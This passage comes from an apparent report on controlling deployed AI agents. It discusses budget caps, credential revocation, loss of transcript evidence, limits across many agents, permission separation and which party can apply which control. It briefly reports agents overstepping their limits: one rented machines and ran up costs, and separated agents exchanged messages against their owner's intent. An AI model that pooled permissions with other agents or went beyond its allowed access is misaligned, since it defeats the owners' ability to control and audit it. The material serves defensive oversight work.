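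Companies have reason to hesitate, because assessors may learn trade secrets, their findings may end up in court, and supporting them takes staff time. Few organisations are qualified to do the work. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these risks. That judgement is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from two short assessments.

One compromise they discuss, meant to reassure companies, is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. This would weaken the whole arrangement, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw, and readers would see mainly the favourable reports.

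A shop with one AI customer service agent can have the controls tested by a staff member who did not set them up, so it does not need a resident assessor. The tester can check which of the agent's actions go unrecorded, whether the monitor flags a planted mistake, and who answers the alert.

### When controls get in each other's way

A budget cap can stop an agent before it cleans up. If an agent rents five large machines for a test and reaches its $5 token budget before switching them off, the machines could go on costing up to $300 a day. The owner can reserve part of the budget for cleaning up, or have a separate program switch off rented machines when the agent stops. The separate program is safer, because an agent stuck in a loop may also spend the reserve.

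Cancelling an agent's credentials causes a similar problem, because it stops the agent from undoing its changes as well as from making more. This is usually worth accepting when somebody has compromised the agent, but the owner then needs a person or another program with the access to make repairs.

Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. An owner can avoid this by sending records to storage outside the container while the agent works.

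If monitoring and the agent draw on the same budget, a long run may use up the money for reviewing it just when a review would be most useful.

### Limits across many agents

Limiting each agent separately does not cap the total that many agents spend or the total harm they do to outsiders. A limit of ten posts a day for each agent would have done little for the dormant wiki if 500 agents had used it, because together they could still have posted 5,000 times a day. To protect a website, the owner has to limit the total that all agents send to it.

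Permissions combine in the same way. An owner might give one agent access to private files and another access to the internet, so that neither has both. If the two can exchange messages, they can leak the files together. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in July although the company had meant to keep them apart, so an owner should test that separation too.

Cost estimates for individual agents can help an owner find the one responsible for a jump in spending. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* reports that AWS introduced such estimates at its latest conference, along with AI budgets and a dashboard. A thousand cheap agents can still add up to a large bill, so the owner also needs a cap on total spending.

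### Who can apply which control

Several parties can usually act on one agent, and each of them has different information.

| Who | What they can do | What they usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to stop or ask for help, monitor calls to it, and cap spending on it | Know what a task requires, or see the customer's bills from other companies |
| Deploying organisation | Set the sandbox, permissions and budgets, and choose who receives alerts | Retrain the model, or get billing data before the provider supplies it |
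| Cloud provider | Limit machines, record activity and cap some services | Tell a machine the customer wants from one it doesn't |
| User | Describe the task, approve actions and stop the agent | See every action, or review four calls a second |

The deploying organisation has the most to do, because only it knows both what the agent is for and what it can reach. It also depends on other parties, since only the company whose service accepts a stolen key can refuse calls made with it.

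Providers can make this work easier, but many of their controls protect only customers who turn them on. Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that in December 2026, AWS added cost controls to Bedrock, its service for using AI models, and a feature that routes tasks between models. AWS reasons that many tasks do not need the most advanced model. Cheaper models reduce the price of each call, but they would not have stopped the DN42 agent from renting machines.

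Individuals are in the weakest position because they often have to do the deploying organisation's job as well as the user's. The DN42 operator chose the permissions, set the deadline and was the only person likely to notice the bill. In a company, a colleague might have questioned the full access or received an alert while the operator was away.

People affected by somebody else's agent have even less control. DN42's members could refuse to register the agent and could limit the traffic they accepted from it, but they could not switch off the machines it had rented.
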